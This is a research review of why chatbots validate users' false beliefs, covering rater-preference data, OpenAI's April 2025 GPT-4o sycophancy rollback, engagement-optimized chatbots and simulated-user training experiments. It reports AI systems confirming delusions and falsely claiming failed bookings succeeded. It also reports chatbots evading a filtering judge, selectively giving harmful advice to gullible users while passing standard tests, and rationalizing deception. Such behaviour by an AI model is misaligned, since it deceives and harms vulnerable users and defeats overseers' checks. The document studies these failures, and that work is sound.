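Two kinds of claim resemble the beliefs in the chat logs of people harmed by chatbots: claims about the nature of AI, such as whether a chatbot is conscious, and claims users make about themselves. On contested claims about the nature of AI, raters favored the more validating answer in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena but not in Community Alignment. When users made unsupported claims about themselves, Community Alignment's annotators favored less agreeable answers by 7.7 points. The other two collections had too few such cases to compare. None of these groups of claims consists specifically of delusions.

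The gap also varied with how open to disagreement each user seemed to the researchers. On unverifiable claims in Chatbot Arena, it was +17.2% when users seemed closed to disagreement and +5.3% when they seemed open. On invalid claims from open users it was −3.5%, so people who invited criticism tended to prefer getting it. From low-stakes to high-stakes claims, the gap rose from 7.8% to 16.3% in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5% to 2.9% in HH-RLHF. Perhaps people with a real problem want reassurance, while crowdworkers imagining one think harder about what could go wrong, but the data can't confirm this.

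Raters also disliked being contradicted without good reason. When only one of two answers wrongly challenged a sound claim, Chatbot Arena voters chose the other answer about 74% of the time. These choices are sensible, though a model could overgeneralize from them too.

### What a small preference can do

Overall, raters preferred inappropriate agreement only slightly. When exactly one of the two answers agreed inappropriately, they chose it about 58% of the time in HH-RLHF, 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment.

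These are close to the mixed pairs in the theory of how optimization amplifies a preference, so the figures can replace the invented 60% in the earlier worked example. If the base policy again endorses a false belief in 20% of its answers and $\beta = 5$, training would raise this share to about 55% with the HH-RLHF figure, 42% with the Chatbot Arena figure and 21% with the Community Alignment figure. The calculation is only an illustration, because it keeps the earlier example's simplifications and treats all prompts as alike.

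A bias confined to certain topics can also matter, because the theory applies to each prompt separately. A model could become more accurate about physics and more flattering about family quarrels, and the average across all prompts might hardly change.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined people's choices but trained no model on them, so they did not test whether this happens. Evidence from 2023 suggests that the outcome is hard to predict from the ratings alone. One test in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* measured how often a chatbot repeats a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. This became less common when the researchers used Claude 2's reward model to choose the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model, but more common during the reinforcement learning that used the same reward model to produce Claude 2.

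### Advice about one's own conduct

Comparisons like those in HH-RLHF mostly come from people with nothing at stake. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied people receiving advice about conflicts, including their own, in three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States.

In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes taken from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. In each dispute, the forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Each participant read one reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, 800 participants described a real conflict from their own past and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds.

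Participants rated the validating replies higher in quality in all three experiments. On a seven-point scale, the differences were 0.64 and 0.90 points for the imagined disputes and 0.46 points for the real ones, or roughly 9 to 15%. In the first and third experiments, participants who received validation also reported 6 to 9% more trust in the chatbot and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions.

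Participants rated the validating replies highly even though the replies made them less willing to mend the conflict. After the live conversations, people whom the chatbot had supported rated how right they had been about one point higher on a seven-point scale, and their willingness to apologize or make amends about half a point lower. When participants with imagined disputes wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had read a validating reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

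Participants often called the validating chatbot objective, fair or honest. People who mistake support for impartial judgment have no reason to mark it down, which may be why they can rate poor advice highly. In the second experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a human had written the reply. These participants rated replies higher in general but still preferred validation, so the preference doesn't seem to depend on a special trust in machines.

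The live experiment compared validation with condemnation, however. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in an earlier version of the paper, which has the same title, that they instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". They did not include a neutral chatbot, partly because participants often took neutral replies as support. A tactful correction might have scored better than condemnation. Even so, the condemning chatbot scored only about half a point lower, out of seven, than the validating one.

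These participants also did not necessarily hold false beliefs. A Reddit community had judged the imagined disputes, which provides a rough moral consensus, but the real ones had no independent verdict. The researchers deliberately chose ambiguous and fairly minor conflicts for the live experiment. The results show that people like support in a dispute where they might be wrong. A claim to have refuted relativity is easier to check, but the person making it may dislike being corrected just as much.

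### Thumbs-up clicks on real conversations

Evidence specifically about delusional beliefs comes from Anthropic's users. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations that could lead people to hold distorted beliefs, hand their moral judgments to the chatbot or let it make important personal decisions for them. The first category is closest to false validation. They rated a conversation as moderate in this category if, for example, the chatbot validated questionable beliefs, and as severe if it confirmed delusional ones or supplied fabricated information.

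The researchers used Claude models to screen and classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, and did not read the users' messages themselves. In a test, more than 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one severity level of a human's. About 0.076% of the conversations, or one in 1,300, had a severe potential for distorting users' beliefs. Sycophantic validation was the most common cause, and outright fabrication was rarer. In one group of conversations, the chatbot answered claims to be a prophet or a divine being with words such as "CONFIRMED". In another, it treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof that someone was stalking the user.

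Sharma and colleagues studied ratings in a different sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had marked thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential for distorting beliefs received a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. The same was true of the other two categories, and the pattern held across subject areas.

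This is direct evidence that users approve of conversations containing the behavior, but it doesn't show that they approve because of it. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, which might also have been warm, long or useful. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a correction. People who seek out a chatbot to discuss their belief that they have a divine mission may also give higher ratings in general. The comparison does count against the idea that users notice false validation and dislike it, since that should have lowered these ratings.

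The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred. Conversations in which users appeared to have adopted a false belief again received more thumbs-up than average. Those in which users had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message the chatbot had written for them, received far fewer. A natural interpretation is that people rate a chatbot poorly when they regret following its advice, but not when they still hold the false belief it encouraged, because they don't know they were misled.

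Part of this contrast comes from how the researchers detected harm, though. They identified adopted beliefs partly by remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which satisfied users make, and regretted actions partly by expressions of regret, which dissatisfied users make. A user who adopted a false belief and later saw through it in a different conversation would not appear dissatisfied in the first one.

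### Who prefers validation, and under which instructions

People favor validation most clearly when the question is personal and they judge an answer by whether they like it. Chatbot Arena voters favored it on moral and interpersonal claims, participants in the experiments favored it when discussing their own conflicts, and Claude's users gave more approval to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs. On factual misconceptions, independent crowdworkers usually chose a well-explained correction, but they did so less often when the error was hard to spot.

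This partly supports the conjecture of Shapira and colleagues that people who rate answers to their own prompts reward sycophancy more than independent raters do. On invalid moral claims, the gap was much larger among Chatbot Arena's voters than among HH-RLHF's crowdworkers, who only imagined having written the request. But across all claims, the crowdworkers favored inappropriate agreement slightly more than the voters did. Any effect may be limited to subjects where people's pride or relationships are at stake.

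The instructions given to raters probably matter too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that Chatbot Arena voters pick whichever answer they personally like, while the setup of Community Alignment may lead annotators to think more explicitly about values. However, the datasets also differ in their prompts, countries and models. Chatbot Arena contains more users who seem closed to disagreement, and Community Alignment contains more questions about morality and the self. Community Alignment annotators in the United States still favored the more agreeable answer to invalid factual claims by 10.1 points, although this rests on only about 125 choices.

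A test of an Anthropic reward model also suggests that the form of the feedback matters. In their raw clicks, users favored conversations that could distort beliefs or take over decisions. Sharma and colleagues also tested a standard reward model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt a chatbot into such behavior and used the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers. Picking from more answers did not substantially increase or reduce the behavior. Training for honesty as well as helpfulness may have offset the users' preference, but the reward model did not reliably discourage the behavior. Because the prompts were artificial and the automated grader was inconsistent, the test could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

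None of these studies showed the same answers both to people who held a false belief and to independent raters, and none asked one group which answer they liked and another group which was more accurate. An experiment that did both could separate the effect of who rates the answers from the effect of what they are asked. This experiment would be easy to run with everyday misconceptions and much harder with someone in Allan Brooks's position.

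## What happens when a model is trained on users' reactions

Users' preference for validation affects a chatbot only if the developer trains on it, and developers usually also train on other signals, which may cancel it out. In April 2025, OpenAI gave users' clicks more influence over the training of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

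### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI typically updates ChatGPT by testing many small changes to the training separately and then combining them in a single model. In April, these included changes related to user feedback, the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations and more recent data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which seemed sensible because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

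The combined model did well in OpenAI's offline tests, which developers run on fixed sets of prompts before any user sees the model. Users who tried it in an A/B test before its release also seemed to like it. OpenAI's published rules for model behavior discourage sycophancy, but none of its required pre-release tests tracked it. Some of the experienced staff who chat with each candidate thought this one "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

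OpenAI's post says that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some worried more about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. They report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to validate users. Three employees told them that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If these accounts are accurate, some of OpenAI's staff had identified the problem before the release.

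The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Over the weekend users posted examples, some well beyond flattery. Fortune reproduces one in which a user claimed to feel like "god" and a "prophet" and the chatbot answered, "That's incredibly powerful." In another, from Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, a user reported having stopped their medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT told them it was proud of them for speaking their truth. Screenshots like these can't show how common the behavior was. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

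In an early assessment, OpenAI writes that each of the changes "may have played a part in tipping the scales on sycophancy when combined." It believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback likely amplified the shift. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a more definite account, in which OpenAI's teams concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

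The episode fits the approval explanation and makes it more plausible, since a weaker check and an extra reward for being liked both favor endorsement. But it doesn't test the explanation, because several things changed at once. To isolate the effect of the clicks, OpenAI would have to train two models that differed only in the reward based on them and measure how often each endorsed false beliefs. Its account doesn't include such a comparison, the weights of the signals, or the size of the increase in sycophancy.

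### Validation before the update and after the rollback

The April version was ChatGPT's default for less than a week, so it can't explain most of the delusional conversations on record. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other company leaders were already getting emails in March from people who said ChatGPT was shedding light on mysteries of the universe. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people in mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and they describe the chatbot as a yes-man for some users throughout the spring and summer.

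The rollback didn't remove the problem either. OpenAI restored a version from late March that employees called GG. Altman had publicly complained that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI didn't go back further because it wanted to keep GG's improvements in math, science and coding.

Training on approval may still have contributed, because OpenAI had used it long before April. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as part of how the company normally teaches its models. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) give more detail, based on internal sources, in the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*. They report that ChatGPT showed users two answers side by side millions of times a day, and that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on a distillation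 of their choices. Employees called this "local user preference optimization", or LUPO.

People who worked on the model told Schechner and colleagues that prerelease versions with heavy training of this kind barely improved on internal tests of science and reasoning but did far better than expected on Chatbot Arena, also known as LM Arena. Engineers kept using the signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that relying on them too much could make the model unsafe. If this account is right, April's update increased the influence of user approval on a model that approval had already shaped. Schechner and colleagues don't report how much of GPT-4o's earlier sycophancy came from LUPO.

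Some of GPT-4o's sycophancy may have come from sources other than users' reactions. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tracked sycophancy across every saved stage of training in models whose developers publish their whole training process. It appeared mainly while the models were learning to predict text and then to imitate good answers, before any training on preferences. GPT-4o isn't one of these models and may have developed differently. But the finding is compatible with approval playing a smaller role, since reward training can only amplify answers that a model already sometimes gives.

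### Engagement as a reward and as a reason to release

A stronger accusation is that OpenAI trained ChatGPT to keep people talking. Families who have sued the company say that it put engagement ahead of safety. The public evidence mostly supports the narrower claim that OpenAI used engagement to decide which model to release.

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers made many versions of the April update and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. They then tested these on users. Four employees said that users preferred the answers of a version called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then the product team treated the rate at which users returned daily or weekly as an important measure of success. OpenAI released HH over the objections of the team that looked after ChatGPT's tone.

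Choosing among a few finished models selects for engagement much less strongly than training on return visits would. In this case, though, the candidates may well have differed in how strongly approval had shaped them. If people tend to return to a chatbot they like, a test of return visits would favor the candidate that approval had shaped most. Selection for engagement could then strengthen sycophancy even if the reward included no engagement signal.

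Schechner and colleagues suggest that a company might keep approval signals despite the risks because they attract users. Training on them increased the number of daily users so much that one person who worked on the model called the increase a "'wow' bump". OpenAI says it has since adjusted its training so that user feedback doesn't become too powerful. But in a December 2025 memo, Altman told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals."

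OpenAI says people return because ChatGPT is useful to them, and no doubt many do. But it also worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to analyze survey responses from more than 4,000 users and run a month-long study of 981 people. On average, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may not have caused this, since lonely or troubled people may use a chatbot more. In either case, these people count as successes if success is measured by daily users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that safety researchers proposed nudging people in very long sessions to take a break. Some colleagues considered the study too small and poorly designed, and the proposal made no progress for months.

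Other companies have optimized engagement more directly. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system at Chai, an app where people talk to chatbots playing fictional characters, mentors and friends. The system started with a 6-billion-parameter model further trained on novels. A separate reward model learned from users' behavior which replies were engaging. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user sent another message. Other versions used star ratings or whether the user had asked for a different reply.

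The app then generated several replies, four in the first experiments, and showed the user the one with the highest score. This is best-of-$N$ selection with predicted engagement as the reward. In tests comparing groups of users with and without the reward model, conversations were up to 70% longer with it, and the app retained over 30% more users. Conversations also became longer as the reward model was trained on more data. Engagement can therefore be an effective reward, at least for chatbots meant to entertain.

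Meta's work on its AI characters went further, because it changed the models themselves. Nie and colleagues released eight versions after the public launch, and seven increased both the breadth and depth of engagement, by up to 8.8% and 19.4% respectively. Nie and colleagues assessed the characters on engagement, safety and how well they followed their descriptions, while Irvine and colleagues measured conversation length and retention. Neither set of results shows whether the more engaging chatbots agreed with more false beliefs.

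### Three versions of one chatbot

Meta has also run the kind of comparison missing from OpenAI's account. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter assistant, varying only how heavily the reward weighted a reply's likelihood of receiving a heart from users. All three were also rewarded for helpfulness and safety. The researchers randomly assigned users to a version and recorded at least a million prompts for each.

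| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | n/a | n/a | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Because only the weight differed, the experiment shows that training on approval caused users to give more approval. The absolute effect was small because hearts are rare. A 28% rise means about 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The most visible change was a more cheerful tone.

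Users often give a heart to a friendly goodbye, and after training, the aggressive version began saying goodbye when no one was leaving. When one user typed gibberish several times, it kept wishing them a wonderful day. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. A model rewarded for keeping people talking would presumably have learned to say goodbye less and ask more questions, so approval and engagement shouldn't be treated as the same thing.

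Han and colleagues did not measure false validation, but it might have increased for two reasons. Their reward model for hearts was poor at telling factual replies from nonfactual ones, so that part of the reward offered little protection against error. A warmer tone may also reduce accuracy. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that training for warmth raised the rate of wrong answers by about 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions and by about 11 points when the user had stated a false belief. But those models were trained directly for warmth rather than on hearts, so the effects may not carry over to Meta's assistant.

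### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested how harmful a chatbot becomes when it is trained on users' approval (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They used simulated users; no company could responsibly run this experiment on vulnerable people. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already received safety training and almost always behaved well in their tests.

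The researchers built four settings. In the therapy setting, users describe a problem such as gambling or anger and say how much they want to give in to it. In the booking setting, the chatbot tries to buy a ticket or reserve a room, but the booking tool always fails with an error the user can't see. In the advice setting, users are undecided about something risky, such as whether to start smoking. In the political setting, users ask questions that reveal their views. The researchers used another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to write about 130,000 openings for these conversations.

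In each round of training, the chatbot talked to the simulated users, and a language model wrote the users' replies when the conversation continued. A language model told to take the user's point of view then rated the chatbot's messages from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They adjusted the chatbot to make answers like those in the thumbs-up conversations more likely and answers like those in the thumbs-down conversations less likely, then started the next round with the new version. They used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which suits this kind of data because it doesn't require two answers to the same prompt.

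Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. The therapy chatbot began to encourage violence, theft and drug use. In one example, a pharmacist who was sure she would soon win a big lottery prize asked about selling medication from work to pay for more tickets. The chatbot praised her confidence, called the plan clever and explained how to avoid being noticed. The booking chatbot learned to claim falsely that the booking had gone through. The advice chatbot left out the drawbacks of risky choices, and users made those choices far more often. The political chatbot was fairly sycophantic before training and came to agree with even the most extreme views.

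The speed of the change surprised the researchers, because the method can only reinforce answers the model already happens to produce. Small differences among acceptable answers were apparently enough to steer training toward the ones users approved of. Each round made slightly more supportive answers more common, so the next round could select answers that were more supportive still. A chatbot that almost never validates harmful plans may therefore be less safe under repeated training than its starting rate suggests.

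Harmful behavior also increased in three other models, versions of Google's Gemma 2 with up to 27 billion parameters, even though the researchers had tuned the training less carefully for them. All four models are small by current standards.

### Harm to a small minority

Real users don't all reward bad advice, and many people in therapy would rather hear a difficult truth. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. Some were "gameable", meaning a chatbot could win their approval by harmful means, and the rest gave sensible feedback. The chatbot also saw notes on each user, which described the gameable ones as gullible or overly dependent on it and the others as independent.

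Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behavior in those users while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. The same trained model gave opposite advice to two users who differed only in how their character was described. We would expect this from the selection formula because the prompt includes whatever the model can see about the user, so good ratings from most users don't necessarily protect the rest.

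The cue could be unrelated to gullibility. In one variation, gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the chatbot learned to tell them apart even faster. In another, both groups opened with identical messages, so the chatbot had to infer the user's group from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others. A month of conversation about cosmic destiny would give a chatbot far more evidence about the user.

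A problem concentrated in 2% of users is hard to see in an average across all users. If the chatbot went from never encouraging these users to always encouraging them, the overall rate would rise by only two percentage points. For comparison, Hill and Valentino-DeVries mention studies suggesting that 5 to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking, although these people wouldn't necessarily reward a chatbot for validating their delusions.

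Standard tests missed most of the change. Williams and colleagues gave their trained models two sycophancy tests from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* and a test for toxic language. Scores often stayed about the same even when every user in training had been gameable. The therapy chatbot trained with 2% gameable users scored no differently from the original model, probably because nothing in the test questions suggests that a gameable user is asking. OpenAI's failure in April was different, because its release process had no sycophancy test. A general sycophancy test might detect a chatbot that flatters everyone but still miss one that validates only some people's delusions.

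The trained models also reproduced a puzzling feature of false validation, which is that a model's general statements about a behavior can contradict what it does with particular users. A model that recommended substance use to gameable users said, when asked, that recommending it is never excusable. Training on approval was enough to produce this contradiction.

### Attempts to prevent it

Williams and colleagues first tried adding examples of safe behavior from HH-RLHF and another public dataset to each round of training. This did little, even when the examples made up 75% of the training data. But it improved the models' scores on the standard tests, which could make things worse, because a developer would see better results while the therapy chatbot went on encouraging its vulnerable users.

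They then had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried giving it a simple instruction, a longer set of principles, and a five-point scale of harm. In another version, they used the removed conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best, and the problem remained for two reasons.

In the booking and advice settings, the judge missed the subtler tricks. When the judge blocked false claims of success, the booking chatbot learned to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York. The judge had access to the failed booking, and its instructions included a warning that hiding errors was deceptive, but it still allowed these conversations.

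In the therapy and political settings, the judge removed most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still became harmful. It had trained only on borderline cases that the judge considered acceptable, and it generalized from these to worse behavior. This suggests that deleting every answer that endorses a delusion might not be enough to prevent false validation. If users consistently prefer the more indulgent of the remaining answers, a model could still learn to become even more indulgent.

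### What the models wrote about their reasons

The researchers also asked a therapy chatbot to write out its reasoning in a private scratchpad before answering. It had been trained without a scratchpad, and 10% of its users in training had been gameable. Its reasoning almost never stopped it from giving a harmful answer. It nearly always justified the answer as good for the user, sometimes by misreading what the user had said. Quite often it also seemed willing to deceive people, supposedly for their own good. It rarely expressed openly harmful motives.

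Williams and colleagues call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning" (RL stands for reinforcement learning), after the human habit of finding reasons for what one already wants to do. They suggest that the model may have absorbed the justifications it gave to users and then repeated them in its private scratchpad. Training rewarded only the answers, so the distortion must have spread from there to the scratchpad.

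These texts are weak evidence about what produced the answers, because a model's written reasoning often doesn't match the process behind its output. The instructions may also have shaped the texts, since a model told to look for a motive will state one whether or not it has one. At first the model gave only vague reasons, such as that a drug would benefit the user, so the researchers told it to keep asking itself why it had each goal until it reached the root of its motivation.

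### How far the simulation can be trusted

The harmful behavior is less surprising given that the gameable users were designed to reward harmful answers. Training the model to increase approval therefore produced such answers. In the advice setting, users who took the risky option went on to have a good experience, which could improve their later ratings. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic, along with a booking tool that always fails.

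They reply that they wanted to show that such behavior can emerge, not how often it does. The experiment with 2% of users also means that the simulation need only resemble a small minority of real people. They consider this resemblance plausible because people like validation, judge advice before they know its consequences and can't see everything a chatbot does. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real people about whether answers were correct.

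The reply deals well with how many users must be gameable, but less well with how clear and consistent their feedback must be. Every simulated conversation received a rating, and the researchers trained on those with the highest and lowest ratings. Real feedback, such as the hearts from Meta's users, is sparse, and people give it for all sorts of reasons. Commercial chatbots also have competing rewards for accuracy and safety, which may be stronger than the safety examples that failed in these experiments. The simulated conversations also lasted only one or two rounds. When the researchers tried up to ten, training became unstable and the models were not significantly more harmful, so the experiments provide little evidence about delusions that develop over weeks.

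Williams and colleagues used simulated users because repeatedly releasing models to real users and collecting their feedback would have been costly and might have raised ethical problems. Claude's real users gave more thumbs-up than average to conversations that could distort their beliefs. This makes it believable that training on real users' reactions would also push a model toward validating false beliefs, but no comparable evidence shows how quickly or severely this would happen.

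The behavior may also spread beyond the conversations that users rate. Within each setting, the trained models behaved harmfully on topics that the researchers had left out of training. Some also behaved harmfully in other settings. A model that had learned only to nudge people toward risky choices also lied consistently about bookings, although no one had rewarded it for lying. The theory of how selection amplifies agreement doesn't cover this spread to unrewarded behavior.

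Developers are also looking for ways to learn more from each user. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes training chatbots directly on ordinary conversations. One method rewrites unsatisfactory answers based on what the user said next, and the other uses a reward model that considers the user's long-term history. That history could help a chatbot learn that a physicist wants blunt criticism, but it would also supply the kind of information that let the simulated therapist identify its gullible patients.

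## Causes other than approval

Chatbots would probably still validate some false beliefs if developers had never rewarded them for winning people's approval. They could have learned to agree by imitating people, or because a developer trained them to be friendly or to satisfy an AI judge. Something in the conversation could also prompt agreement. Any of these causes could operate instead of approval training or alongside it. No developer has published a comparison of two commercial chatbots that differ only in whether their training rewarded approval. The evidence comes from separate experiments on each cause, many of them with small models.

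### Imitation of human text

A base model learns to continue documents, and people who write to each other often share opinions. When someone explains in a forum post why they distrust a vaccine, the next person to post is quite likely to agree. A model that has learned this pattern may agree with a user simply because agreement usually comes next.

Researchers disagree about whether base models are sycophantic. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) traces the disagreement to 2022, when Perez and colleagues found that large base models already tended to agree with users' stated opinions, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback neither strengthened nor removed the tendency. In 2023, Wei and colleagues found the same tendency in Google's larger PaLM base models, and it grew when they trained the models to follow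 instructions. That year, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist reran one of the 2022 tests on OpenAI's base models and found almost no sycophancy, although some later instruction-trained versions clearly agreed with users.

Yao and colleagues think such studies disagree partly because they measure different behaviors. They tested 13 versions of open models from five families, mostly with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions. In some tests they put a claim such as "I think the answer is B" before the question, and in others they objected after the model answered.

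For claims that came before the question, they measured how far the claim moved the model as well as whether the answer changed. Write $p_0$ for the model's probabilities without the claim and $p$ for its probabilities with it. The model's lead is the log odds of its own answer $\hat a$ against the suggested answer $x$. The push is the part of the lead that the claim takes away:

$$\text{push} = \ln\frac{p_0(\hat a)}{p_0(x)} - \ln\frac{p(\hat a)}{p(x)}$$

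The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original lead. If a base model has a lead of 1 and the claim pushes it by 2, it switches. If later training raises the lead to 5, the same push no longer changes the answer, even though the claim influences the model just as much.

Every base model gave weight to these claims, and more weight to a professor's than to those of a stranger who is nearly always wrong. Part of the effect came from naming an option at all, since a sentence that mentioned the option without endorsing it had at least half the effect of the professor's statement. Later training mostly preserved the ranking of sources but made the original answers' leads over the alternatives two to twenty times larger. The released models therefore changed their answers less often, even though the claims influenced them no less.

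By contrast, when the user objected to an answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," the base models mostly kept their answers, while the trained versions abandoned correct answers more often. When the user instead suggested a wrong answer at this point, the trained versions adopted it on 61 to 100% of the questions they had got right. The same sentence placed before the question had changed only 12 to 52% of their answers. In the Tülu 3 family, models gave way to a bare objection most often after training on example answers, and preference training reduced this. In OLMo 2, they did so more often after every stage.

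*Don't Blame The Preferences* covers a wider range of behavior in three open models. One test measures how often a model gives up a correct answer under increasingly elaborate objections. Another measures how often it agrees with an opinion the user has stated, where 50% would be neutral. A third measures how often it validates people who ask for advice, avoids giving them direct guidance or accepts their assumptions. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic answers at each stage.

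| Test | Model | Base | After imitating example answers | After preference training | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Shares the user's opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
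| Validates or avoids challenging | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine rows, by 4.2 points on average. One of the largest late increases came from training OLMo 3 with rewards for verifiable answers, which shouldn't depend on approval. After that stage, the model agreed with users' opinions 11.7 points more often.

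The two studies conflict on how base models respond to objections. Yao and colleagues found that they mostly stood firm, while the table shows them giving up well over half of their correct answers. Differences in method could matter here. In the study behind the table, some objections cited sources, and another language model judged the written replies. Yao and colleagues counted only cases in which the model still answered with a letter. Base models are also bad at holding a conversation, so it can be hard to tell deference from confusion.

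A more serious complication is that models can pick up the effects of approval by imitation. Many of the example answers used to train these open models came from large chatbots that developers had already trained on human preferences, so a small model could copy a tendency to agree that approval had produced in a larger one. Recent web text also contains many chatbot conversations, so even a base model may learn from them. This can't explain the 2022 result, however, because those base models were older than ChatGPT.

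The training data provide evidence for both causes. The researchers behind the table found a pattern of internal activity linked to agreeing with users, then measured how strongly each dataset activated it. Example answers and preference data scored about the same on average, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many example answers. Within the preference data, the answers people or AI judges had chosen scored higher than the rejected ones in all three models. Such patterns may also form as early as pretraining. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites researchers who found one at that stage and could still use it to steer the finished model.

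So small open models might show most of the agreement found in these tests even without preference training. None of the tests involved delusions, though, and agreeing with a user's politics may have different causes from telling someone that they can't die. Agreement learned through imitation also increases the effect of approval, since reward training amplifies agreement most in a model that already agrees fairly often.

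### Training for warmth

A developer may want a friendly chatbot regardless of whether friendliness raises its ratings. Friendly people often soften hard truths to avoid conflict, so a model that learns to sound like them might also learn not to contradict anyone.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this without using any ratings. Their paper, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, is the final version of the 2025 warmth study mentioned earlier. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and told GPT-4o to rewrite all 3,667 replies in a warmer style while keeping the meaning and facts the same. They then trained five models, ranging from an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama to GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies. They asked the original and warm versions questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and conspiracy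 theories.

The original models answered 4% to 35% of the questions incorrectly, depending on the subject. The warm versions' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average, with the largest increase, 8.6 points, in medicine. The difference was larger when the user stated a false belief, and reached 12.1 points when the user also expressed an emotion. Sadness had an especially large effect, widening the difference to 11.9 points even without a false belief. In one example, a user who was feeling down said they thought the Earth was flat. The original model corrected them, while the warm one expressed sympathy and agreed.

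To check whether any further training would have had the same effect, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. These versions made about as many errors as the originals, or fewer. Warm answers were also shorter, but a difference of 7 points remained after adjusting for length. Scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, except in the smallest model, so the training hadn't simply made the models less capable. Just instructing a model to be warm also increased errors, but by a smaller amount and less consistently.

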